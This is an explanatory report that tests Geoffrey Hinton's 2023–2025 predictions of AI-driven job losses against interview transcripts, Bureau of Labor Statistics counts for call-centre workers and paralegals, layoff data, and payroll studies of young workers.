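# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023–2025 predictions of AI job losses, checked against the evidence

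## What Hinton predicted and why he expected it

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems, won him the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He worked at Google for about ten years before retiring in 2023 at 75, and is now a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto.

Between 2023 and 2025, Hinton repeatedly predicted that AI would take over what he calls mundane intellectual labour, meaning routine office work such as answering complaints, handling calls or summarising documents. He made most of these predictions in interviews and talks. They mix capability claims, about what AI will be able to do, with employment claims, about how many people will have jobs in one occupation or in the whole economy, and he often moves from one to the other within a single answer. A capability claim can come true while the matching employment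 claim fails, because employers may not use AI for a job until years after it becomes able to do it, and those that do use it may keep the same staff and sell more.

### The forecasts in date order

The New York Times published the earliest of these interviews on 1 May 2023, as Hinton left Google. He said that AI "takes away the drudge work" and "might take away more than that". Neither quotation mentions an occupation or a year. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), in Fortune magazine, repeats both quotations and also paraphrases Hinton as saying that AI could make nontechnical jobs irrelevant.

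At the Collision technology conference in Toronto that June, he doubted that anyone could "confidently predict" a net gain in jobs, because there was no precedent for chatbots replacing people who produce text. Web Summit, which organised the conference, reports in *Godfather of AI on surviving the AI revolution* that he also recommended plumbing as a career for young people.

In May 2024 Hinton told the BBC programme Newsnight that he was "very worried about AI taking lots of mundane jobs". TechSpot reported that he had advised people in Downing Street to consider a universal basic income, a fixed payment to everyone. He thought the wealth AI created would go to people who were already rich unless the government stepped in. In the same interview he gave a 50% probability that people would have to confront an AI trying to take over in five to twenty years, but he gave no such figure for job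 losses.

Hinton stated the forecast at greatest length on 16 June 2025, on Steven Bartlett's podcast The Diary of a CEO. He said that "for mundane intellectual labor, AI is just going to replace everybody" (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025), but immediately added that one person with an AI assistant might do what ten people did before. On that reading, "everybody" means nine jobs in ten. He named call-centre staff and paralegals among the people at risk.

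Near the end, Bartlett asked whether huge job displacement was more probable than not, and Hinton called it "definitely more probable than not". Displacement here means jobs lost because AI does the work, whether through layoffs or reduced hiring. When Bartlett pressed him for a time frame, Hinton said only that it was already beginning to happen, and mentioned an article about graduates struggling to find jobs. This is his most confident claim about employment, but he set no deadline for it. He was more willing to give a date for superintelligence, AI that outdoes people at almost everything, which he guessed was ten to twenty years away.

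Two passages in the transcript are easy to misattribute to Hinton. Bartlett played a clip of Elon Musk talking about the "deliberate suspension of disbelief" that keeps him motivated, and Musk's lines appear under Hinton's name. Bartlett also told the story of a company that went from just over 7,000 employees to 3,600 and would reach 3,000 by the end of the summer, citing private messages with a chief executive he did not name. Hinton only remarked that it was happening already.

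Hinton put his claim about the whole economy most starkly in September 2025, when he told the Financial Times that rich people would use AI to replace workers and that the result would be "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits". He blamed the capitalist system for this, not AI itself. In the same interview he said that people who tell you what is going to happen "are just being silly". Both remarks appear in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2026), an article dated 12 January 2026 that first ran on 6 September 2025. Fortune has also reissued its report of a talk Hinton gave in November 2025, with updated wording. Neither article contains a new forecast.

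On 31 October 2025, an interviewer on Bloomberg's Wall Street Week asked Hinton whether the money going into AI could pay off without destroying jobs. Hinton believed that it could not: "to make money you're going to have to replace human labor". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* (Ma, 2025) reports that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon were together on course for $420 billion of capital spending in the next fiscal year, up from $360 billion. Spending on this scale is good evidence of what the companies hope to sell, but much weaker evidence of what will happen to employment. Investors can be wrong, and Hinton himself described the companies as "betting". A company can also earn money from tools that help the same staff to do more.

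He was more guarded in November 2025, in a conversation with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University. He said that "a large number of people" thought "massive unemployment caused by AI" very likely. *'Godfather of AI' says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2025) reports that he accepted AI would create some jobs but expected far fewer than it would eliminate. He compared forecasting to driving in fog, with a clear view of the next year or two and no idea of what lies ten years out. He gave no date for the unemployment, so it is impossible to tell whether he expected it within the next year or two. Soon afterwards he made a weaker claim than the "everybody" of June, writing in Time magazine that AI would "likely replace most jobs that involve mundane, intellectual labor" (quoted in Baab, 2025, *The 'godfather of AI' says the AI jobs wipeout is just beginning*).

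Hinton made his only forecast for a specific calendar year on 28 December 2025, in an interview on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025). He said that in 2026 AI would get even better and "we're going to see it having the capabilities to replace many, many jobs". This forecast is about what AI will be able to do rather than how many jobs will be lost, and it can be checked at the end of 2026.

Hinton then made a claim about employment, with a looser deadline. He said that the length of the tasks AI can do doubles about every seven months, and that in coding it had gone from a minute's work to projects of about an hour. In a few years, he said, AI would manage projects that take months, and there would then be "very few people needed for software engineering projects". At that rate, going from one hour to a working month of about 165 hours would take a little over seven doublings, or about four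 years and four months, so AI would reach month-long projects in the spring of 2030.

Several outlets turned the statement about 2026 into a forecast of job losses. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, wrote that AI would improve "enough to wipe out more human workers". Baab's article ran under a headline about a "jobs wipeout". Alleyne (2025), in *A Stark Warning*, went furthest, reporting that Hinton predicted millions of jobs could disappear by 2026. Hinton gave CNN no number of jobs and did not say that employers would act on the new capabilities within the year. Ma and Baab also misreported the seven-month doubling as AI doing the same task faster and faster, when Hinton was talking about the length of the tasks AI can complete.

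### Why faster work might mean fewer workers

Hinton's favourite example is his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. She used to take 25 minutes to read a letter, think about the reply and write it. Now she scans the letter into a chatbot, checks the draft, occasionally asks for a revision, and finishes in five minutes. Hinton told Bartlett that she can therefore answer five times as many letters, so the service needs a fifth as many people like her.

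The hours of work an employer needs equal the amount of output multiplied by the time each unit takes. If the number of letters stays the same and each takes a fifth of the time, the service needs a fifth of the hours, and four in five jobs disappear.

But the number of units may not stay the same. When a service gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it, and how much more depends on the elasticity of demand: the percentage by which the amount bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose that wages are the whole cost of the service, that the price falls in proportion to the time, and that the elasticity, e, is the same at every price. The price then drops to a fifth, and the amount bought grows by a factor of 5^e. Each unit still needs only a fifth of the labour, so the change in employment is

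5^e × 1/5 = 5^(e−1).

If the elasticity is 1, the extra demand exactly makes up for the time saved. Jobs disappear if it is below 1, and the occupation grows if it is above 1, even though each worker produces five times as much.

Wages are seldom the whole cost, however. If they are half of it, and AI does not make the other half cheaper, cutting working time by 80 per cent lowers the price by only 40 per cent. Employment is then multiplied by (1/0.6)^e ÷ 5, where e is the elasticity of demand, and e has to be at least about 3.15 for total employment not to fall.

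| Elasticity of demand | Jobs left out of 100 if wages are the whole cost | Jobs left out of 100 if wages are half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 26 |
| 1 | 100 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 224 | 43 |

These figures also assume that the AI itself costs nothing and that the employer passes the whole saving on to customers. If the employer keeps the saving as profit, the price stays the same and customers have no reason to buy more. The "huge rise in profits" that Hinton expects would therefore make job losses in an occupation worse.

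His niece's work probably belongs near the top row of the table, because patients do not normally pay for replies to complaints, and quicker answers give them little reason to complain more often. The health service could still use some of the time saved to write fuller, more careful letters. Each reply would then take longer than five minutes, and fewer than four in five jobs would be lost.

Hinton made an exception for health care. He argued that if doctors became five times as efficient, everybody could have five times as much care for the same price, and that there is almost no limit to how much care people can absorb. Five times the care for the same total spending implies an elasticity of exactly 1, so the number of doctors would stay the same. The exception fits his reasoning better as a point about any service that people want much more of once it gets cheaper than as a forecast about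 an industry, which is how Burleigh (2025) presented it in *The 'Godfather of AI' says this sector will be safe*. Hinton expects jobs like his niece's to shrink in number, even though she works for a health service.

"Most jobs, I think, are not like that," he told Bartlett. His whole forecast depends on this claim, because he uses it to generalise from one office to the labour market, and he gave no measurements to support it. Elasticity varies by occupation, and economists can estimate it only from how buyers respond to price changes.

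### Cash machines and new jobs

A shrinking occupation leads to mass unemployment only if the people who leave it cannot find other work. Hinton thinks that AI has more in common with the machinery of the Industrial Revolution than with the cash machine. Optimists point to earlier technologies, and he called the cash machine their classic example. By his account, many bank tellers kept their jobs when the machines arrived and got more interesting things to do. But nobody can have a job digging ditches by hand now, because a machine digs them so much better, and he expects routine thinking to lose its value as muscle did. He answered people who say that new jobs will appear by asking what new jobs AI is going to create if it can do all mundane intellectual labour, a question that CP24 (2025), a Toronto news channel, also quoted. He thought only very skilled people would have work that AI could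 not just do.

The ditch-diggers are an awkward example for Hinton, because machines took over their work but later generations found other jobs, many of them in offices. To break that pattern, AI would have to learn new tasks about as fast as employers think of them. It would need to be capable of nearly all mental work, which is a far stronger claim than that it can answer complaint letters. Hinton does hold the stronger view for the long run. When Bartlett asked what would remain for people, he suggested some kinds of creativity, for a while, but said that nothing would remain with superintelligence.

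But Hinton thinks superintelligence is ten to twenty years away. To predict mass unemployment before then, he needs a separate argument that there will be too few new jobs even while AI still has large gaps. He told Sanders that he expected this, but his question to the optimists does not show it, because he assumes in asking it that AI can already do all the routine work.

### The radiologist forecast of 2016

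Hinton had made a similar forecast before, with a deadline. At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. He compared a working radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff but has not yet looked down. His prediction about AI's performance was a claim about capability, but his advice to stop training radiologists also implied a claim about employment, because it made sense only if hospitals would soon need far fewer of them.

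The number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. This is his estimate, not an official count, but pay and vacancies also suggest strong demand. The average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology posts, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days.

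Hinton first explained his 2016 prediction about radiologists to the New York Times in May 2025. He said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. He went further in a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, calling it a bad prediction and giving reasons.

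One was elastic demand. The radiologist's time is a significant part of the cost of a scan, so when AI speeds up the reading, scans get cheaper and hospitals do more of them. The other was his mistaken picture of the job. He had based it on a former student, a qualified doctor with a physics PhD who did not particularly like people and had found a post reading scans all day and never talking to anyone. Other radiologists discuss treatment with patients and advise colleagues, and some carry out procedures. According to Herpfer, AI shortened part of the work and the doctors spent more time on the rest.

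Elastic demand explains only some of the 25 per cent rise in radiology caseloads between 2018 and early 2025. Cheaper, faster imaging contributed, but so did an ageing population and wider health insurance, which would have increased the number of scans at any price. Payment rules also protected radiologists, because Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

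The technology also came more slowly than Hinton had expected. AuntMinnieEurope reported that by May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 1,000 AI applications for medicine, about three quarters of them in radiology. Most of these tools detect only one thing, such as a lung lesion, so a doctor still has to read the rest of the image.

Hinton still expects AI to do nearly all the reading of scans eventually, with radiologists stepping in for a few tricky cases, but he has dropped his claim about their employment. When the interviewer asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than today, he said he did not know for sure.

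His later forecasts do allow for elastic demand, as the exception for health care shows. They are more likely to make the other mistake. He judged a profession by one former student in 2016 and used one niece as his example of the future of office work in 2025. Herpfer argues that a complex job survives until AI can do every task in it, citing accountants, who moved into advisory work when spreadsheets took over their calculations in the 1990s. Hinton does not think this will help people whose service has a limited market. In the June 2026 interview he again singled out call centres, where he considers demand "not so elastic", and said that AI would replace everyone who works in them.

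## Call-centre workers and paralegals

Hinton singled out call-centre workers and paralegals in his June 2025 interview with Bartlett. "If I worked in a call centre, I'd be terrified," he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He also expected that paralegals, who do research and paperwork for lawyers, would not be needed "for very long".

A year later, in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton described demand for call centres as not very elastic, giving the examples of people who ring to complain about a bill or ask for a cheaper account. He added that the staff are poorly trained and badly paid and often do not know the right answer, but that AI would. He gave Bartlett no separate argument about paralegals.

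The US government counts the workers in both occupations every year. Its latest count is for May 2025, a month before the Bartlett interview, so it can be used to check Hinton's remark that job losses were already beginning, but not what he expected to happen next.

### What the official count measures

The count comes from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers how many people they employ in each of about 830 occupations. It leaves out the self-employed, private households and most farms.

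According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the Bureau contacts between 186,000 and 189,000 workplaces twice a year and pools six of these rounds, covering three years, into one estimate. The figures for May 2025 therefore include answers from as far back as November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. The Bureau updates each workplace's total headcount from unemployment-insurance records, but it estimates the mix of occupations from the pooled answers. If a bank replaced half its telephone staff with programmers in early 2025, the change might not fully appear in the published count for another year or two.

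Pooling also makes changes from one year to the next hard to interpret, because consecutive counts share four of their six rounds. According to *Longitudinal data from the Occupational Employment Statistics survey*, an article in the Bureau's own journal, the published estimates are "not designed for making comparisons over time". *OEWS Wages*, from California's labour agency, the EDD, also discourages such comparisons and lists changes in procedure among its reasons. Comparing May 2022 with May 2025 is better than comparing neighbouring years, because those two counts share no rounds.

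The 2022 figures below come from the paralegal and customer service pages of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022*, and the 2024 figures come from the Bureau's *National employment and wage data*.

| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,879,840 | 2,725,930 | 2,595,750 | −9.9% |
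| Paralegals and legal assistants | 345,240 | 367,220 | 392,880 | +13.8% |

Sampling error is too small to explain either change. The Bureau put the standard error of its 2022 estimates at 0.7 per cent for customer service and 1.8 per cent for paralegals.

Most of the fall in customer service jobs came after May 2023. Employment fell by 0.7 per cent in the year to May 2023, by 4.6 per cent the following year, and by 4.8 per cent, or 130,180 jobs, in the year to May 2025.

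"Customer service representative" is a much wider category than "call-centre worker". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* puts only 269,120 customer service representatives, about 9 per cent, in business support services, the industry that includes outsourced call centres. Many of the rest work for shops, insurers and banks, some on the telephone and some face to face. By 2025 business support services employed roughly 213,000, about 8 per cent of a smaller total. The two figures come from slightly different series, but outsourced call centres appear to have lost about a fifth of these jobs in two years, twice the rate for the occupation as a whole.

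### Eighteen occupations

In November 2024 the Bureau listed both jobs among 18 likely to be affected by AI. Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* prints the full list, which also includes secretaries, translators, sales representatives and models. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a Bloomberg story, reports that employment in the group fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the health-care industry, the fall was 1.6 per cent, for the second year running.

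Most of the 1.6 per cent fall across the other 17 occupations was in customer service, rather than spread across many kinds of office work. The 17 have roughly 9 million jobs between them, so the net loss was about 145,000, and customer service alone lost 130,180. Some of the others also shrank, including general secretaries, by 1.8 per cent, but paralegal jobs grew by 7 per cent. The Bureau cautioned that its list "should not be considered exhaustive or definitive".

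### Other reasons for the fall in customer service

Employers hired heavily in customer service after the pandemic, and some of the later fall reversed this. The Bureau's separate survey of households, in FRED's *Employed full time*, counted 1.86 million full-time customer service representatives in 2021 and 2.16 million in 2023. The number fell to 1.94 million in 2024 and then barely moved, to 1.93 million in 2025, which was still above the 2021 level. The series excludes part-time workers, who may have lost more jobs. But if AI had been replacing staff faster and faster, full-time jobs should have fallen more in 2025 than in 2024.

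Self-service was replacing some call-centre work long before ChatGPT, as customers checked balances and changed bookings on websites and telephone menus. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* attributes falling demand to self-service systems, social media and mobile applications, especially in retail. Companies are now adding generative AI to these systems, which makes it harder to tell which jobs the older technology would have removed anyway.

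Job advertisements are more recent than the OEWS data, but they measure hiring rather than employment. *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*, by the technology research and advisory company Forrester, puts American customer service postings about 10 per cent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs are still above theirs. Pay growth in customer service has stalled since May 2025. Forrester thinks that staff numbers are no longer tied to the number of enquiries, and that employers need fewer beginners. A weak economy would reduce postings of every kind, so it does not easily explain why customer service has done worse than other work. Offshoring could explain the gap just as well as AI could.

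In August 2026 the Bureau projected that the occupation would shrink slowly, from 2,666,000 jobs in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035. The projected loss of 141,800 jobs, or 5 per cent, is only slightly more than the loss the OEWS recorded in the year to May 2025. The projection is little help in judging whether Hinton is right, because the Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It warns in its *Employment Projections* (2026) that the method would probably not give reasonable results if progress were much faster, which is what Hinton expects.

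The occupation could still shrink quickly without layoffs. In the same projection, the Bureau expects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or move to other work. If employers stopped filling these openings, the occupation would lose about a tenth of its jobs in a year.

### Two million jobs in the Philippines

Call-centre work in the Philippines has grown every year since 2016, nearly doubling to about 2 million jobs in 2025. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, takes these figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, who used data from the country's IT and business process association. The total probably includes IT support and back-office staff as well as people who answer phones.

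Slok argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, the damage would appear first in the Philippines and India, where many people do outsourced work. But unemployment has fallen in both countries, in the Philippines from 9 per cent in 2021 to about 5 per cent in July 2026. He attributes the growth in call centres to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. He argues that AI makes each customer contact cheaper, so companies pay for more of them. Slok thus claims that demand is elastic, which Hinton denies.

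The Philippine figures do not prove it. Employment was already rising years before generative AI, so something else must have started the growth, most likely low wages. A Filipino call-centre worker earns between about $243 and $1,948 a month, compared with an average of $2,866 in the United States. Low wages also weaken Slok's argument about where to look first, because a company saves more by automating an American job than a Filipino one. 2021 was also a pandemic year, so unemployment would probably have fallen since then with or without AI.

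The growth fits offshoring at least as well. The Philippines has added an average of roughly 100,000 of these jobs a year, and the United States has lost about 95,000 customer service jobs a year since May 2022. The American decline is small enough for offshoring to account for much of it, though these may not be the same jobs, since the Philippines also serves other countries and American companies have been moving work there since the 1990s.

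AI may be helping companies move work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Rogelberg that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when software removes language barriers. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University found that an early translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. An American who lost a job this way would have lost it partly because of AI, but a person in another country would be doing the work.

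The Philippine figures count against Hinton in one respect. Companies were still adding call-centre staff in Manila in 2025, and they would have had little reason to if AI could already replace everyone in a call centre at a lower cost.

### What AI does to the number of staff

*Generative AI at Work* (2023), a field study by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the best measurement of AI's effect on this work. They followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that was introducing an AI assistant. The assistant read the chat with the customer and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. Because the company gave agents access at different times, the researchers could compare those who had the tool with those still waiting for it.

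Call-centre agents who used the AI assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34 per cent, while the most experienced gained almost nothing, apparently because the tool passed on the best agents' practices to beginners.

The study measured productivity, not employment, but we can calculate the effect on headcount for a fixed number of enquiries. If agents resolve 14 per cent more enquiries per hour, the company needs about 12 per cent fewer hours, because each enquiry takes 1/1.14 of the time. A team of novices only would need about 25 per cent fewer. The fivefold speed-up of Hinton's niece implies a cut of 80 per cent. The field study is much better evidence than her example, but it tested an early assistant, from before ChatGPT, that only helped people to answer. Many companies now let AI handle enquiries from start to finish,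 which saves all of the agent's time on those enquiries.

Hinton's interviewer in June 2026 said he had heard from people who build AI for customer service that it handles the simple requests, such as password resets. They also told him that the average call to a person is getting longer, because staff now have time to be more useful to the customer. Longer average calls are weak evidence that staff are being more useful. If a centre takes 100 calls, 60 simple ones lasting 3 minutes each and 40 difficult ones lasting 12, the average is 6.6 minutes. If AI then takes all the simple calls, the average rises to 12 minutes although no conversation has got longer, and the centre needs 27 per cent less of its staff's time. The difficult calls would have to last 16.5 minutes on average to keep all the staff busy.

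Companies' own experience is mixed. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that the company had cut 4,000 customer service roles because "I need less heads". Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so he had a commercial reason to say this. The unnamed chief executive in Bartlett's story, who was halving his workforce, said AI agents could handle 80 per cent of customer enquiries, a figure nobody outside the company can check.

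Other companies cut too many jobs. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began hiring people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, but withdrew the cuts the next month and apologised. The staff's union had said that calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime to handle them.

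The bank's reversal involved 45 jobs, compared with 4,000 at Salesforce, and Klarna went on using its assistant. These cases show that some managers overestimated what AI could do in 2024 and 2025, but they are poor evidence about later systems. Forrester gives more lasting reasons for keeping people: many companies will not automate work where a mistake could bring legal or financial liability, and others have not connected their AI to the records it would need. The cost of running the AI also sometimes cancels out the savings.

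### Paralegals

The official count of paralegals has risen, although Hinton forecast that it would fall. It was 392,880 in May 2025, up 25,660 (7 per cent) from a year earlier, while total employment grew by 0.8 per cent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not expect this growth either. In August 2025, its *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* projected that the occupation would barely grow, from 376,200 jobs in 2024 to 376,800 in 2034. The May 2025 count was already 16,000 above the 2034 figure. The Bureau expected AI to limit growth by speeding up research and document preparation. In August 2026, it projected that legal occupations as a whole would grow about as fast as the average for all jobs by 2035.

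Research and drafting best fit Hinton's phrase "mundane intellectual labour", but they are only part of a paralegal's job. Paralegals also investigate the facts of a case, obtain sworn statements, arrange meetings with clients and witnesses, and handle exhibits at trials. Hinton made the same mistake about radiologists when he treated reading scans as their whole job. Legal secretaries may be more vulnerable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects that their number will fall by 5.8 per cent over the decade, partly because of AI.

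None of this explains why paralegal jobs have grown so fast. Cheaper legal work might have brought in more clients, or law firms might be giving paralegals who use AI tools some of the work that junior lawyers used to do. There is little evidence from the firms. The official counts do not record which employers use AI, so they cannot show whether the firms that do are hiring more paralegals or fewer. Because the OEWS pools three years of survey responses, the latest count reflects staffing in 2023 and 2024 more than what firms have done with newer systems.

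### A judgement on each job

Hinton was right that customer service employment in the United States would fall, and a beginner in an American call centre has good reason to worry. His claim that AI will replace everyone there is still far from coming true. At a decline of 4.8 per cent a year, employment would take about 14 years to halve, so it would have to fall much faster to match his forecast. AI has probably caused part of the fall, but the end of the hiring boom, older self-service systems and offshoring could together explain most of it.

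The employment data so far do not support his forecast for paralegals. It is too early to call the forecast false, because he made it a month after the latest count and never said how long "very long" was. The count for May 2026, which the Bureau has yet to publish, will be the first to include answers that employers gave after he spoke. The occupation has grown by nearly 14 per cent in three years, so a fall in that count would be a clear break with the trend.

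## Mass unemployment and the wider job market

Hinton told the Financial Times in September 2025 that AI would cause "massive unemployment", but the American unemployment rate has barely moved since his warnings began. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put it at 3.7 per cent for May 2023, when he announced he had left Google, and at 4.1 per cent for June 2025, the month of the Bartlett interview. It was 4.0 per cent in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

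The unemployment rate fell in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. It fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which consists of everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. People who give up looking do not count as unemployed, so AI could put people out of work without raising the rate. But even if all 1 million had stayed in the labour force of about 170 million and found no work, unemployment would be only about 4.6 per cent.

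Hiring was also stronger in 2026 than in 2025, even though AI had improved a great deal. Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month up to October, compared with 9,700 in 2025, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). The article attributes the weak hiring in 2025 to high interest rates and erratic trade policy. Later revisions and the November loss lower the 2026 average to about 70,000.

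Hinton has never said what unemployment rate would count as massive. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has been more specific. He has said that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* Even 10 per cent would mean about 10 million more unemployed Americans than there are now.

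### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 for which employers named AI as a reason, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). American employers laid off or dismissed 1.7 million people in July 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover*, 2026) and 1.6 million in September (Newsroom America, *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September*, 2026). Employers therefore blame AI for about one in 330 layoffs and dismissals.

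The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, recorded 38,579 in May 2026, about 40 per cent of all the cuts announced that month. In October it recorded 1,265, the fewest of the year.

Goldman's count may be too low, because it leaves out companies that freeze hiring and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also be too high. Brookings, an American think tank, points out that chief executives can take more pride in blaming layoffs on AI than in admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not AI can do those employees' work. Andy Challenger, of the firm that tracks the cuts, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI, even if AI was not taking over the work.

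Goldman's own model is meant to include the hiring that no longer happens. Lichtenberg reports that, as of June 2026, it estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. That is twice the announced layoffs, but over a year it adds up to less than 0.1 per cent of American jobs.

The losses are spreading, however. Goldman's analysts wrote in August 2026 that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that by late October they also saw effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers aged 35 and over suffered most after losing a job to AI, and that finding a new one took about five weeks longer.

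Few workers of any kind are losing their jobs, though. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that employers laid off or dismissed only 1 per cent of staff in October, close to a historic low. Vacancies rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the fields where AI seems most likely to replace people. However, the overall hiring rate did not change.

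### Exposed occupations as a whole

If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, employment should be falling in the occupations with the highest exposure. Exposure is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or is already used for. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tests this with records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group and about 6 per cent in the whole sample.

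*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) similarly found, using government data, that jobs and pay both grew between 2019 and 2024 in occupations whose tasks suit AI. The data end before the latest models, and growth before ChatGPT may hide a later slowdown. In 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory measured workers' exposure to AI by what people actually use the company's Claude models for. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but some signs of slower hiring of young people.

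The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. Brookings reports that the mix has changed about as fast since ChatGPT as it did after computers reached the market in 1984 and the internet in 1996. This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, but the mix would not reflect some kinds of job loss. It would stay the same if every occupation shrank by a tenth, or if employers stopped hiring 23-year-olds and kept more 50-year-olds in the same occupation.

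### Young workers

In June 2025, the only evidence of displacement Hinton gave was an article about graduates struggling to find work. The payroll study supports him more on this point than on any other. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 per cent of its starting level instead of 110). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report this gap as their main result. It was 15 per cent in July 2025, and they found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

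A gap this size hardly shows up in national unemployment, because it affects few people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two exposed groups at the start. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be less than 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9 per cent, because more young people worked in other occupations.

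Hiring of young staff fell further behind in the jobs most exposed to AI, but employers were not dismissing them faster. Departures fell at least as much in these jobs as in the least exposed ones. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms that adopt generative AI with firms that do not, and also found fewer people entering junior positions. Layoffs may play some part, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees.

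If AI caused the drop in hiring, the drop counts as displacement and fits Hinton's prediction that one person with an AI assistant will do the work of several.

### Is AI the reason?

The best evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, and did not fall in the same way where they mostly work with the model. The link between handing tasks over and falling employment weakened steadily with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a beginner knows, and worse at what people learn from years of practice.

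Higher interest rates, which make expansion more expensive, are one rival explanation. Rates began to rise in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Advertisements for jobs exposed to AI also began to fall that year, according to work by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet that Brookings summarises. Morgan Frank and colleagues found much the same.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. When they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. They add that by November 2022 young people in exposed jobs had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later fall cannot be just the end of a pandemic boom. This only partly answers the advertising evidence, because a drop in job advertisements takes time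 to reduce employment. Rates have also not returned to low levels. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) still lists elevated interest rates among the reasons employers are holding back.

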